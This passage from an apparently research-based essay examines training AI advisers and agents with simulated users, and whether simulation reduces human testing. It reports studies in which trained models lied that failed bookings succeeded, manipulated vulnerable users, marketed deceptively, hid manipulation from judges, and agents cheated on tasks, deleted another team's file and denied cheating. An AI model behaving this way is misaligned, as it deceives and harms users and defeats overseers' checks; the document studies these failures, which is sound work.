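| Booking travel | Appearing to succeed, since the user couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim the booking went through, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
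| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, and it could be limited to vulnerable users. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users easy to exploit, with background details suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Tests that average over many users would tend to miss harm to so small a group. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language.

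Williams and colleagues built these users to be exploitable, and describe the risky-action setting as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users would. The researchers didn't test the models on people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They point instead to concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead the people evaluating it.

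A more realistic customer in training might have helped the agent in *LOGIGEN*, but more realistic ratings would not have solved this problem. If some real people reward a chatbot for encouraging their worst ideas, training with an accurate simulator will teach the assistant manipulation that works on those people.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later found a similar trade-off in ordinary commerce when they trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, and the models were deceptive even when instructed to stay truthful. Developers still train on simulated approval. Naous and colleagues did so in 2026, and the checklists they used to test their assistants would not reveal deception.

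### Exaggerated confidence that made people more accurate

An assistant can also learn to mislead people for their own good. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) came very close to training an assistant on a simulation of how people use its advice, with the outcome checked. Participants chose between two answers to questions about a painting's period, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online posts, or a person's income. They marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker.

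From 246 people and nearly 8,000 responses, Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of uptake with two parts. One predicts whether a person will change their response at all, which happened about half the time. The other predicts how far they will move. The researchers then looked for the way of reporting confidence that would make the simulated people's final answers most accurate. Let A be the advice on a scale where 0 means complete uncertainty and the sign indicates which answer it favors. The confidence shown to the person is

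1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) × (α|A| + β)))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the person sees the original confidence. A larger α makes the displayed confidence rise faster, and a positive β sets a minimum. With β = 1, the person never sees less than 73% for the recommended answer. The formula can't change which answer the advice recommends. Training produced a large β, so the person saw high confidence even when the original confidence was low.

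The researchers tried the exaggerated advice on new participants, 50 for each kind of question. In the US, it improved accuracy on nearly every kind. Although the model of people was fitted in another country, the exaggerated advice also raised accuracy among participants in the UK, by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities compared with the original advice.

The favorable reading is that the exaggeration corrected people's tendency to give too little weight to advice that is better than their own opinion. In the original data, participants' accuracy on paintings rose from 64% to 76% with honest advice, but remained below the accuracy of the advice. If people treat "70%" as if it meant 55%, a tool that shows a higher number may leave them with a more accurate belief.

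The unfavorable reading is that people lost information they needed to decide for themselves. Suppose the payment tool's estimate is that the fix is safe with probability 85%. If waiting until after the holiday means a loss of 1 unit and a faulty release means a loss of 10, shipping has an expected loss of 1.5, so the engineer should wait. If the tool instead reports 95%, the expected loss from shipping appears to be only 0.5, and the engineer ships. The tool's answer is "safe" in both cases. Exaggeration can therefore make people more accurate about whether the fix is safe but worse at deciding whether to ship it.

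Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their advice can mislead people, and they don't recommend the method for practical use. The advice was right 78 to 90% of the time, compared with 64 to 73% for people on their own, and the gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. A skilled engineer has less to gain from being pushed toward the tool's answer. The experiment also assumed that people don't change. Anyone who used such a tool for months might notice how often its confident answers were wrong and start to discount them. The tool would then have to exaggerate its confidence more to get the same effect.

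The favorable reading seems right for a single yes-or-no question when the tool is more accurate than the user. The unfavorable reading better fits the engineer's decision, which depends on the tool's level of confidence and on costs that the tool may have no information about. Most decisions worth bringing to an adviser also depend on these things.

A more realistic model of people made honesty less rewarding in this experiment than in the one by Band and colleagues. Both projects used the same logarithmic rule to score the probability that a person placed on the right answer. Band and colleagues simulated a reader who relied fully on the text, so honest confidence earned the highest reward. Vodrahalli and colleagues simulated people who underused advice, as real people do, so exaggerated confidence earned more than honest confidence.

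### Training for the person's own learning

The exaggerated advice improved people's decisions, but nothing suggests that it improved their judgment, their ability to decide well when the advice is wrong or missing. A developer who wants better judgment has to reward it separately. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a task where people chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person.

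On each question, the system could give no help, offer an explanation alone, give a recommendation with an explanation, or provide both on request. The researchers first recorded 142 people receiving randomly assigned kinds of help. They then used reinforcement learning on those records to find which kind worked best in each of 64 situations, defined by things such as the person's knowledge and how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The reward was

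r = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

where p is 1 if the person got the current question right and d is 1 if they later got a question on the same concept right without help. Setting λ to 0 trains the system for accuracy and setting it to 1 trains it for learning.

In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy version reliably made people more accurate than constant recommendations did. In the smaller experiment, participants who enjoy effortful thinking scored 75% with it, compared with 59% without help and 71% for the AI alone. The learning version taught people more than the accuracy version only in the smaller experiment, and only among participants who enjoy effortful thinking less. In the larger experiment, the two versions did not differ significantly on later questions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was weak and that the second experiment gave people too little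 practice.

The accuracy gains probably overstate what a real tool could achieve. The accuracy version worked largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong. It could do this because the system's description of each situation included whether the AI was right, which a real tool can only estimate.

In the larger experiment, among people who get less enjoyment from thinking, those who always got explanations without recommendations followed the AI's mistakes more often than those who got both, but they also gained more skill at deciding without the tool. A simulated user that predicts only whether someone follows the advice would capture the harm but not the gain in skill, which is a concern for training that rewards uptake alone.

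Buçinca and colleagues used records of real people because they thought the field understood human decisions too poorly to simulate them. They note that researchers had expected explanations to teach people when to trust an AI, but that explanations generally don't. If a simulated user had been built on that expectation, training would have rewarded a tool for giving explanations even when they didn't teach real people this.

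### Scoring outcomes and simulating hindsight

The most direct remedy for manipulation is to score what happens to people instead of how they rate the conversation. A chatbot that lies about a booking gains nothing if the reward depends on whether a ticket exists. When the real outcome isn't available in time, a developer can simulate it, as Liang and colleagues did for their shopping chatbots. In their study, 200 people each shopped with a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or on feedback based on the simulated outcome.

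| Chatbot trained on | Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | Rating afterwards | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers were about equally happy with both chatbots at the end of the conversation. They found out which one had served them badly only when they learned what they had bought. No end-of-conversation survey of real or simulated people would have distinguished the two chatbots.

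The model that simulates the outcome doesn't see the conversation, to keep the chatbot's claims from influencing the result. Liang and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the simulated outcome matters. In simulation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings ended with a utility of −0.71. Training with outcomes from a 70-billion-parameter model produced a utility of 0.18, and training with outcomes from the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model still produced 0.12.

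The shop was an easy case because customers could ask only about the price and one feature they needed, the chatbots' answers were written in advance, and the outcome was visible immediately. The results of many decisions take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from looking only N steps ahead shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1), where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, a 10-step view can leave out up to 31% of the possible total value, and a 30-step view up to 4%. This assumes that the simulated steps are right, which is hard to achieve when a model has to predict a nurse's next ten years. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation.

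Outcome scores also leave some problems unsolved. *LOGIGEN* checked outcomes, but its agent still adapted to one simulated customer. Vodrahalli and colleagues scored accuracy, which rewarded exaggeration. Hindsight removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the simulator still predicts what the person does, so an assistant can still be rewarded for any message that influences simulated people more than real ones.

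### Using more than one simulator

Training with several simulators makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one of them. If four simulators make independent errors of the same size, averaging their scores halves the error. In the earlier example, the averaged score would overrate the best of 1,000 replies by 0.08 instead of 0.16. A developer could also use the lowest of the four scores, or reduce the reward when the simulators disagree, since disagreement suggests that the conversation is unlike those they learned from. Suh and colleagues similarly suggest simulators that estimate their own uncertainty.

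The evidence for this remedy is thin. *LOGIGEN* found a benefit from raising the temperature, which varied one model's replies, but left combining different models to future work. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that simulators share, and Mehri and colleagues found that most simulators behave much alike. If all four accept any confident recommendation, they will all make the same mistake. Simulators built in different ways should help more than copies with different personalities. For example, one might be fitted to recorded decisions and another fine-tuned on people's messages.

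A developer can instead keep one simulator out of training and use it to decide when to stop. In *LOGIGEN*, a developer using the scores with GPT-4.1 would have stopped the retail run after about 600 or 700 steps, even though the training reward gave no reason to. This check takes little extra work, but it becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who saves twenty versions of an assistant and keeps the one that scores best with the held-out simulator is also selecting for that simulator's errors. The cross-simulator tests by Suh and colleagues also showed that a large gain with an unfamiliar simulator can translate into very little gain with people, so a developer still needs periodic checks with real users.

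### Penalizing persuasion that ignores the truth

The persuasion environment in UserRL rewarded the assistant for changing a simulated user's opinion, whether or not the new opinion was correct. Where the right answer is known, developers can fix this by rewarding movement toward it and penalizing movement away from it. The assistant could still use false urgency or flattery to persuade users of a correct answer, so a developer might also penalize such tactics.

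The nearest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of traveling instead, which was harder for a judge to spot. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data helped less. Even when they made up 75% of the data, the model remained harmful, although its scores on standard safety tests improved.

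*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of 15 manipulation risks in 1,000 simulated conversations, found something similar without training. Rules against manipulation reduced it, but pressure to reach a goal could push models toward more covert emotional tactics. The benchmark's targets were simulated people, who may not resist as real people do, and an AI judge decided what counted as manipulation.

Both results suggest that a penalty reduces the dishonesty a judge can recognize and pushes the tool toward behavior the judge can't. Some kinds of dishonesty can be detected without a judge. When a tool states its confidence as a number and the answers are known, a program can compare its confidence with its accuracy and penalize the gap. In the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, that would have ruled out the exaggeration but also lost the accuracy it added, an average of 5.2 percentage points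 for the UK participants. A developer who wants people to be able to rely on the tool's stated confidence would have to accept that loss, at least until people learn to give honest advice the weight it deserves.

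## Whether simulation removes the need to verify or only moves it

Most safeguards against an exploited simulator end with a test on real users. A skeptic can turn this into a general argument against simulated uptake:

1. A reward based on simulated uptake is only as good as the simulator's predictions of how people respond to advice.
2. Those predictions have to be right for the advice that the trained tool will give.
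3. Training produces new advice, so records of past responses cannot show that the predictions are right.
4. Only tests with people can show it.
5. So simulation moves human testing from the tool to the simulator, without removing it.

Most of this is sound, but the conclusion leaves open how much testing remains. If simulation cut the number of human conversations a developer needed from half a million to a few thousand, still needing those few thousand would be a minor drawback.

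### What past data can show

Premise 1 is too strong, because errors that are the same for every message cancel out in training, and Shu and colleagues' imperfect response model still helped produce useful hints. But showing that the hints worked required a test with people, as premise 4 implies. Premise 2 stands, because even the worst-case bound on a simulator's error applies only to conversations that the trained assistant produces.

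The formal case for premise 3 comes from social science, where some researchers want to replace human participants with language models. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain why a model's accuracy on past cases doesn't justify replacing people with it. If the model saw the test scenarios during training, its accuracy on them overstates its accuracy on new ones. The replacement also requires that the model's errors be unrelated to whatever the study compares. In one demonstration they describe, predictions that were 90% accurate gave an estimate off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A tool developer compares messages, so a simulator that is right 90% of the time can still mislead the developer if its mistakes favor confident messages.

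Developers can offer a guarantee about a simulator when they can list every scenario in advance and test the simulator on a random sample of them. That would work for a tool that chooses among twenty fixed warnings, but not for one that writes its own, because training searches for messages that a random sample would rarely contain.

Still, premise 3 requires more certainty than people usually demand of a model. If a simulator has often predicted responses to unfamiliar advice correctly, its record is a reason to trust its next prediction, though not a guarantee. People disagree about how good such a record could be.

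### Recht's criticism and the case for simulated people

The computer scientist Ben Recht is among the critics of "silicon sampling," the practice of asking language models the questions that researchers would otherwise put to people. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), he distinguishes prediction from measurement. An election forecaster can use any model that works, with or without polls, because the ballot count will show whether the forecast was right. A public opinion survey is meant to measure something that no later count will reveal, and Recht sees no reason to believe that simulated respondents can measure it accurately. They also show no diversity within a demographic category. In Recht's example, language models give similar answers for all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog.

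Recht accepts that language models are excellent at prediction and cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which the models forecast the results of preregistered economics trials with surprising accuracy.

This distinction favors simulated uptake over simulated satisfaction. Nobody may ever know how much a review of the payment fix was worth, but the release log shows whether the engineer shipped. A developer can hide that record from the simulator, ask for the probability of shipping, and score the answer. Developers can therefore train a simulator to predict uptake much as they train models on mathematics. This is the best reply to the skeptic, because it replaces the question of what a review was worth with one whose answer developers can check. A simulated rating from 1 to 5 is closer to the kind of measurement that Recht distrusts.

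However, the log records only how the engineer responded to one message, and training requires knowing how the same engineer would have responded to a different one. Reviewers also use their most alarming messages for the worst faults, so the log mixes the effect of the message with the effect of the fault. Developers can separate the two by varying messages at random, if they are willing to give some engineers worse advice.

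In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend using language models to simulate people. They argue that five problems are tractable: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, a tendency to please, humanlike results that come from processes unlike human ones, and failure in unfamiliar situations. One of their examples is a game in which two players each pick a number from 11 to 20. Players get that many points, plus 20 more if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. Language models nearly always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more, with a median of 17. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving the model richer background, such as interview transcripts, fine-tuning it on data from experiments, and asking it to forecast as an expert instead of playing a role.

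Their strongest evidence is a study of 70 preregistered experiments on representative US samples. GPT-4's predictions of the average effects scored 91% on a noise-adjusted measure, compared with 84% for laypeople. Anthis and colleagues describe this as 91% of the variation, but an older model scored −9% on the same measure, so the figures must be correlations. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83% of the variation, which is still impressive. Anthis and colleagues note that the study didn't report accuracy on the results that people found hard to predict, where a simulator would be most useful.

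Hullman and colleagues describe another comparison with less encouraging results. Across 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human data showed none. If a single model had both rates, a significant effect in its simulated data would be no evidence that the effect was real. These figures are the highest across several models, and some of the missing effects were probably real but too small for the original study to detect. Still, training involves searching for messages that work, and a simulator that produces effects almost everywhere is poor at identifying them.

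Anthis and colleagues recommend simulation for pilots and exploratory studies, where mistakes do less harm, and say that only rigorous testing can justify wider use. Training a tool resembles a pilot as long as a test with people follows, because a bad simulator then wastes money without harming users. Their argument therefore supports training on simulated uptake but not skipping the final test. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometrics, similarly concludes that simulated subjects "amplify, rather than fully replace, human subjects."

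### Ranking two tools

A developer often needs to know only which of two tools is better. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems on the Web* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) points out that a simulator doesn't have to be perfect for this, since equal errors about both tools leave their order unchanged. It recommends using simulation to pick out the most promising systems and then testing those with real users.

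This works only if the simulator makes similar errors about both tools. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that otherwise the ranking can be reversed. They study language models as judges, but their mathematics applies to any substitute for a real score. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and 84 of those answers are right. Two models both get these 84 questions right. Of the other 16, model A gets 5 right and model B gets 10.

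| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Really correct | 89 | 94 |
| Correct according to the judge | 95 | 90 |

Model B loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Real models don't fit this pattern as neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used a judge with 79% accuracy to rank ten leading models of 2024, the order changed a great deal.

A simulated user could penalize a better tool in the same way. If a new kind of review persuaded real engineers to give up a mistaken belief but the simulated engineer kept it, the simulated results would not show the improvement. Ranking tools with a simulator is also unfair if only one of them was trained with it.

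Dorner and colleagues also show how accurate a simulator must be to guarantee a ranking. If simulated and real outcomes agree in a share p of cases, each tool's score can be off by 1 − p in either direction, so the ranking is certain only when the tools' scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − p). To guarantee detecting a rise in good decisions from 70% to 75%, the simulator would have to match reality in more than 97.5% of cases. That requirement assumes the worst case, and a developer who has measured the simulator's errors on both tools can rank them with less agreement.

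### How many people a simulator can replace

Measuring those errors with people and subtracting them is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects many simulated results with a few real ones. Suppose a simulator predicts that engineers using a tool will decide well in 80% of 100,000 cases. The developer then gives 200 similar cases to real engineers, who decide well in 74% of them. For the same 200 cases, the simulator had predicted 81%. It was seven points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 7 = 73%. In general,

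estimate = mean of f over N simulated cases + mean of (y − f) over n real cases

where f is the simulator's prediction and y is the real outcome. The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is badly wrong, provided that the real cases are a fair sample and the simulator did not train on them.

A bad simulator can make this estimate noisier than the human results alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves that problem by giving the predictions a weight, which shrinks toward zero when they are uninformative. With the best weight and plenty of simulation, the variance of the estimate is

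σ² × (1 − r²) / n

where σ² is the variance of the real outcomes and r is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. Without a simulator it would be σ² / n. The number of people needed therefore falls by a factor of 1 / (1 − r²). As an example, take the 2,500 human decisions required to detect the rise from 70% to 75%.

| Correlation r | Reduction factor | Human decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
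| 0 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1,875 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 900 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 475 |
| 0.95 | 10 | about 240 |
| 0.995 | 100 | 25 |

Most of the savings come only at high correlations. A simulator with a correlation of 0.8 would be very good by current standards, but the developer would still need more than a third of the people. The last row is only a rough guide because the formula assumes large samples. Better statistical methods won't help much. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) explains that, for estimating an average, no method that remains unbiased in large samples can do better than this.

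Results so far are near the top of the table. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. That gain of about 13% implies a correlation of around 0.35. In two large social surveys, the gain was up to 14%.

These gains are smaller than GPT-4's correlation of 0.91 on the 70 experiments might suggest, because that correlation was between average effects. Here r concerns single outcomes, which are much harder to predict, even for a perfect simulator. Suppose engineers decide well with probability 0.5 in half of cases and 0.9 in the other half, and the simulator reports the exact probability for each case. Its correlation with what engineers actually do is only 0.44, so the developer needs just 19% fewer people. If the simulator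 instead plays out one decision per case, the saving drops below 4%.

Dorner and colleagues give a rule of thumb for simulators that make yes-or-no predictions. If the simulator predicts outcomes correctly less often than the tool's users decide well, it can't cut the number of people needed to test the tool by more than half. If users decide well 85% of the time, for example, the simulator would have to be right more than 85% of the time to exceed that limit. A simulator that always predicted "good decision" would already be right 85% of the time without giving the developer any useful information.

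Chen and colleagues show that when a developer tries both tools on the same cases, the saving depends instead on how well the simulated difference between the tools correlates with the real difference. A simulator might predict very well which releases engineers misjudge but be no better than chance at predicting which of two reviews would help them. The reverse is also possible, and would be better for the developer.

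A general language model may not be worth using as the simulator. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes measuring how much human data an ordinary algorithm would need to predict as well as the language model does. If a few hundred decisions would be enough, the developer could collect those instead.

### Why the correction doesn't repair the reward

Prediction-powered inference evaluates a finished tool. It doesn't correct the reward at each training step, because it produces one correction for a whole set of cases. Taking seven points off every rollout's score has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each score.

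Training would need a separate correction for each message. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that fit a second model to predict the first one's errors, and a developer could adapt these methods to rewards. But the second model would also have to be accurate about advice nobody has received yet, so premise 3 would apply to it too.

### How much human testing remains

The modest training run in the earlier cost example had 512,000 conversations. Suppose a developer simulates all of them. Shu and colleagues fitted their response model to 21,263 human decisions, and testing the finished tool takes another 2,500. Together that is less than 5% of 512,000. If the developer also pauses training ten times to update the simulator, collecting 2,000 new decisions each time, the total is still under 9%.

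The effect on delay is larger. When outcomes take a year to appear, each training step on real outcomes takes a year, while testing the finished tool once takes one year in total. The skeptic is right that human testing has moved, but in this example it has also shrunk by a factor of more than ten. The example is favorable because Shu and colleagues studied a simple choice between two options. A response model for long conversations would need more data, and nobody knows how much more.

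A developer can also use one simulator for many tools. If ten tools shared the 21,263 decisions, each would need about 2,100. Every human test of a new tool would also reveal mistakes in the simulator, so it could improve with use, unlike a one-off user study. But sharing works only when the tools advise similar people on similar decisions. A simulator of engineers is weak evidence of how nurses would respond, and each tool still needs its own final test because it gives new advice. A shared simulator can also give every tool the same fault. If it wrongly rewards confident language, all ten tools may learn to sound confident, and comparing them with one another won't reveal the problem.

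### When people get used to a tool

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. A common illustration is Fort Knox, where the US government stores gold. Nobody has ever robbed it, so the records show no connection between the number of guards and the number of robberies. Removing the guards would still be a mistake, because they deter robbers.

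A tool's way of giving advice is a policy in this sense, and how people respond to it depends on their experience of it. With the earlier losses of 1 unit for waiting and 10 for a faulty release, an engineer who heeds a correct warning is 9 units better off, and one who heeds a false alarm is 1 unit worse off. Training produces a tool that warns more often, so it catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. The simulator learned from engineers who used the old tool, and engineers who experience more false alarms may respond differently.

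| Per 100 releases | Old tool | New tool, simulated | New tool, after engineers adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Correct warnings | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Share of warnings heeded | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Units saved | 40 | 52 | 32.5 |

The simulator was exactly right about engineers when the developer built it, and the new tool looks 30% better than the old one. Once engineers notice that most warnings are false, the new tool is worse than the old one.

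The fall to 50% is hypothetical, but people do adjust their trust. *When AI Persuades* (2026), an experiment on misleading AI explanations, found that participants' average trust rating was 4.1 after they caught one such explanation and nearly 2.0 after they caught ten in a row. Ten good explanations in a row raised it from 4.2 to above 5.8. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that models predict a user's trust better when they include the user's past interactions with the system.

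Economists who accept Lucas's argument try to model the goals and constraints behind people's behavior, because these should stay the same when policy changes. The equivalent here is a simulated engineer who remembers how often past warnings were correct and trusts the next one accordingly. Balog and Zhai list this ability to learn among the properties that make simulated users more realistic. Extra false alarms would then lower the simulated engineer's trust, and the reward would fall. But the developer would have to simulate months of use, in which one false alarm affects the response to many later warnings. Checking the result would also require records of real people over months.

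Short tests with people have the same weakness. In a study where each participant works through ten cases, few will learn how far to trust the tool. Prediction-powered inference can't correct for habits participants haven't formed yet. Premise 4 therefore overrates human testing, since the responses that matter are those of people who have used the tool for some time.

### Cheating on checkable tasks

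The skeptic may be holding simulated users to a standard that automatic checks don't meet either. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

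The UK government's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. Most of the models would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A verifiable reward therefore needs checking too, and simulated uptake is not the only reward that can be exploited. The range of cheating rates suggests that cheating isn't inevitable, but these tests measured finished agents and don't show why some cheat less.

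Cheating on a checkable task is easier to catch than unrealistic behavior by a simulated user. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool that searches the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. The evidence is in the transcript, and a developer who finds, for example, a deleted file can add a check for it and rerun the task the same day. A transcript of a simulated conversation may contain no such evidence. If the simulated engineer heeds a warning that real engineers would have ignored, the developer can find out only by giving the warning to real engineers.

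## Whether better simulation would favor advisory tools over autonomous agents

If developers could build simulated users that respond to advice as real people do, advisory tools would become easier to train, but so would the many autonomous agents that also have to deal with people. Most of the training environments with simulated users that Lin and Tomlin list are already for agents that do a job for the user, such as building a website or fixing code from an incomplete request.

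### Simulated customers in agent training

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents on 165 retail and airline tasks from tau-bench, with GPT-4o playing the customer. In each conversation of up to 30 turns, the agent can question the customer, look up records and change the database. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares eight attempts at each task. Training went through the tasks 25 times, for a total of about 33,000 conversations.

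Before this, the model had learned to imitate about 2,000 worked examples. The table shows the scores that *MUA-RL* reports for a 32-billion-parameter model on tau-bench's successor, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

| Tasks | Original model | After imitating examples | After training with simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50.2 | 58.2 | 67.3 |
| Airline | 23.5 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
| Telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.3 |

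Practice with a simulated customer improved all three scores. On the telecom tasks, where the customer does part of the repair, more than half of the improvement made up for losses from the imitation stage. The retail and airline scores may overstate the agent's ability, because the training set was as large as tau-bench and tau-bench's successor keeps the same two settings. Nobody tested the agent with real customers.

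The original check also required the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items of clothing were in stock. Zhao and colleagues, who added a simulated customer to the training, dropped this requirement because it got in the way of learning to use the database tools. It was the only part of the score that concerned what the customer learned. During training, the agent handed fewer customers over to human staff. That is an improvement when the agent can finish the job, but a handover that leaves the task unfinished gets no reward, even if a person should have made the decision.

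Arora, Nigam and colleagues (2026) describe a similar choice in *Beyond Static Evaluation*. At Uber AI Solutions, they built a simulated environment for training support agents. Its main reward compares the agent's final actions with the right answer and is "blind to the agent's natural language output". When they rewarded outcomes alone, the agent misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the attempts that training reinforced, and made something up in about 4%. They added separate checks to catch these errors. An adviser that misinforms a customer has failed at its main job, whereas for an agent this is a side effect that developers can try to remove.

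### How much more advisers would have to gain

Simulation that helps both kinds of system offsets the lean toward autonomy only if it helps advisers more. Suppose a year's work would add 10 units of value to an agent and 4 to an adviser, and better simulation raises these figures to 14 and 7. Although the adviser's figure grows by 75% and the agent's by only 40%, a company that puts all its effort into the more valuable project still chooses the agent, whose lead has widened from 6 units to 7. A company that divides its effort in proportion to the returns would raise the adviser's share only from 29% to 33%.

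Advisory tools have more room to improve because the value of advice always depends on someone's response, whereas developers can train an agent to fix bugs without simulating anyone. But advisory tools also need better simulators. For an agent scored by a database check, a simulated customer who supplies the right order number is good enough, even if it is more polite than real customers. An advisory tool needs simulated people whose decisions change as real people's would. Simulators of the simpler kind already exist, so agents are likely to benefit first.

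A company can also choose advisers for reasons other than the return, as humans& seems to have done.

### Whether the simulator could replace the expert

A good enough user simulator might make an advisory tool unnecessary. To train a tool that advises release engineers, a developer needs a simulator that predicts whether an engineer will ship a release or wait. If the predictions are accurate enough, the company could act on them directly, without the engineer.

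How well that would work depends on what determines the engineer's decisions. Suppose the simulator estimates the probability of each decision as accurately as the written records allow, and then always picks the more likely one.

| What lies behind the engineer's decisions | Engineer is right | Simulator is right |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips, with a 30% chance of error in every case | 70% | 100% |
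| A misconception that affects the same 30% of cases every time | 70% | 70% |
| Knowledge missing from the records, which makes waiting right in 30% of cases that look alike | 100% | 70% |

If the engineer's errors are random slips, always picking the decision the simulator predicts is likelier removes them, so the simulator decides better than the engineer. But the simulator copies any fixed misconception, and it can't use what the engineer knows if the records omit it, for example that the only colleague who understands the payment code is away for the holiday. A simulator can therefore predict people as well as the records allow without being competent to replace them, just as a perfect simulator of a weak chess player would play weak chess. Much of what an adviser's simulator has to predict, such as which warnings an engineer will misread, doesn't help decide whether to ship.

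The substitution argument is harder to rebut if the company can train an agent without the simulator. To score a simulated engineer's decisions, the developer must already know how well each action turns out in each training case. The same scores could train an agent to choose the action itself, without the simulator's errors. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, the model trained to classify the posts itself was far more accurate than the people who read the hints. So when outcomes can be checked well enough to train an adviser, it is usually easier to train an agent that replaces the person being advised.

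A person may still have to decide. One reason is that the engineer knows things the agent doesn't, although the agent could ask about them, much as ResidencyRL's model questions its patients. A stronger reason is that, however accurate the software is, a hospital may require a physician to approve every treatment, and a company may want a named engineer to be accountable for every release. These rules can change, and people can comply in name only, by approving whatever the agent proposes.

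Some decisions belong to a person because the values at stake are theirs. Even an accurate prediction of whether a nurse will retrain as a teacher doesn't give anyone else the right to make that choice. But these decisions have no agreed outcome score, so developers can't train either an adviser or an autonomous agent on checked outcomes. Simulating how people use advice therefore favors advisers mainly where outcomes can be checked and a person has to decide anyway, as is often true of treating patients and releasing software. This covers a lot of important work but leaves out many of the decisions people most want help with.

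### Human models as the product

A model of a person could also be worth having for its own sake. Biddulph (2026), in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, worries that language models may think very differently from people, which would make it hard to give them the aims people want. An AI that did whatever a particular human would do would avoid this problem and be, "in some sense", trivially aligned with that human. Biddulph thinks such a simulator might not be very hard to build, since a language model trained only to continue human text already roughly imitates people.

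Biddulph then assumes a simulator that is faithful on any cognitive task, works much faster and more cheaply than a person, and can be copied as many times as needed. Such a simulator would be enough to transform society, though Biddulph warns it could also be very harmful and destabilizing.

Faithful simulators look harder to build than Biddulph suggests, given the evidence on fidelity. In HugAgent, even the best models predicted people's answers about new situations much less accurately than the people's own earlier answers did. A faithful simulator might also not stay faithful, because developers could train it further on checkable tasks, which would make it more capable and less like the person it originally simulated. Biddulph sets this possibility aside by assuming that the most capable AIs are pure human simulators.

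Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes a personal version in which a model keeps learning one user's personality, values and preferences, partly by asking for corrections. It is meant to amplify the user rather than replace them. Like the chief executive or board of a company staffed by AI agents, the user decides what is worth doing, and the agents work out how to do it. The model would also screen messages for manipulation and scams. Gwern rates the proposal's chance of being right overall only as "possible".

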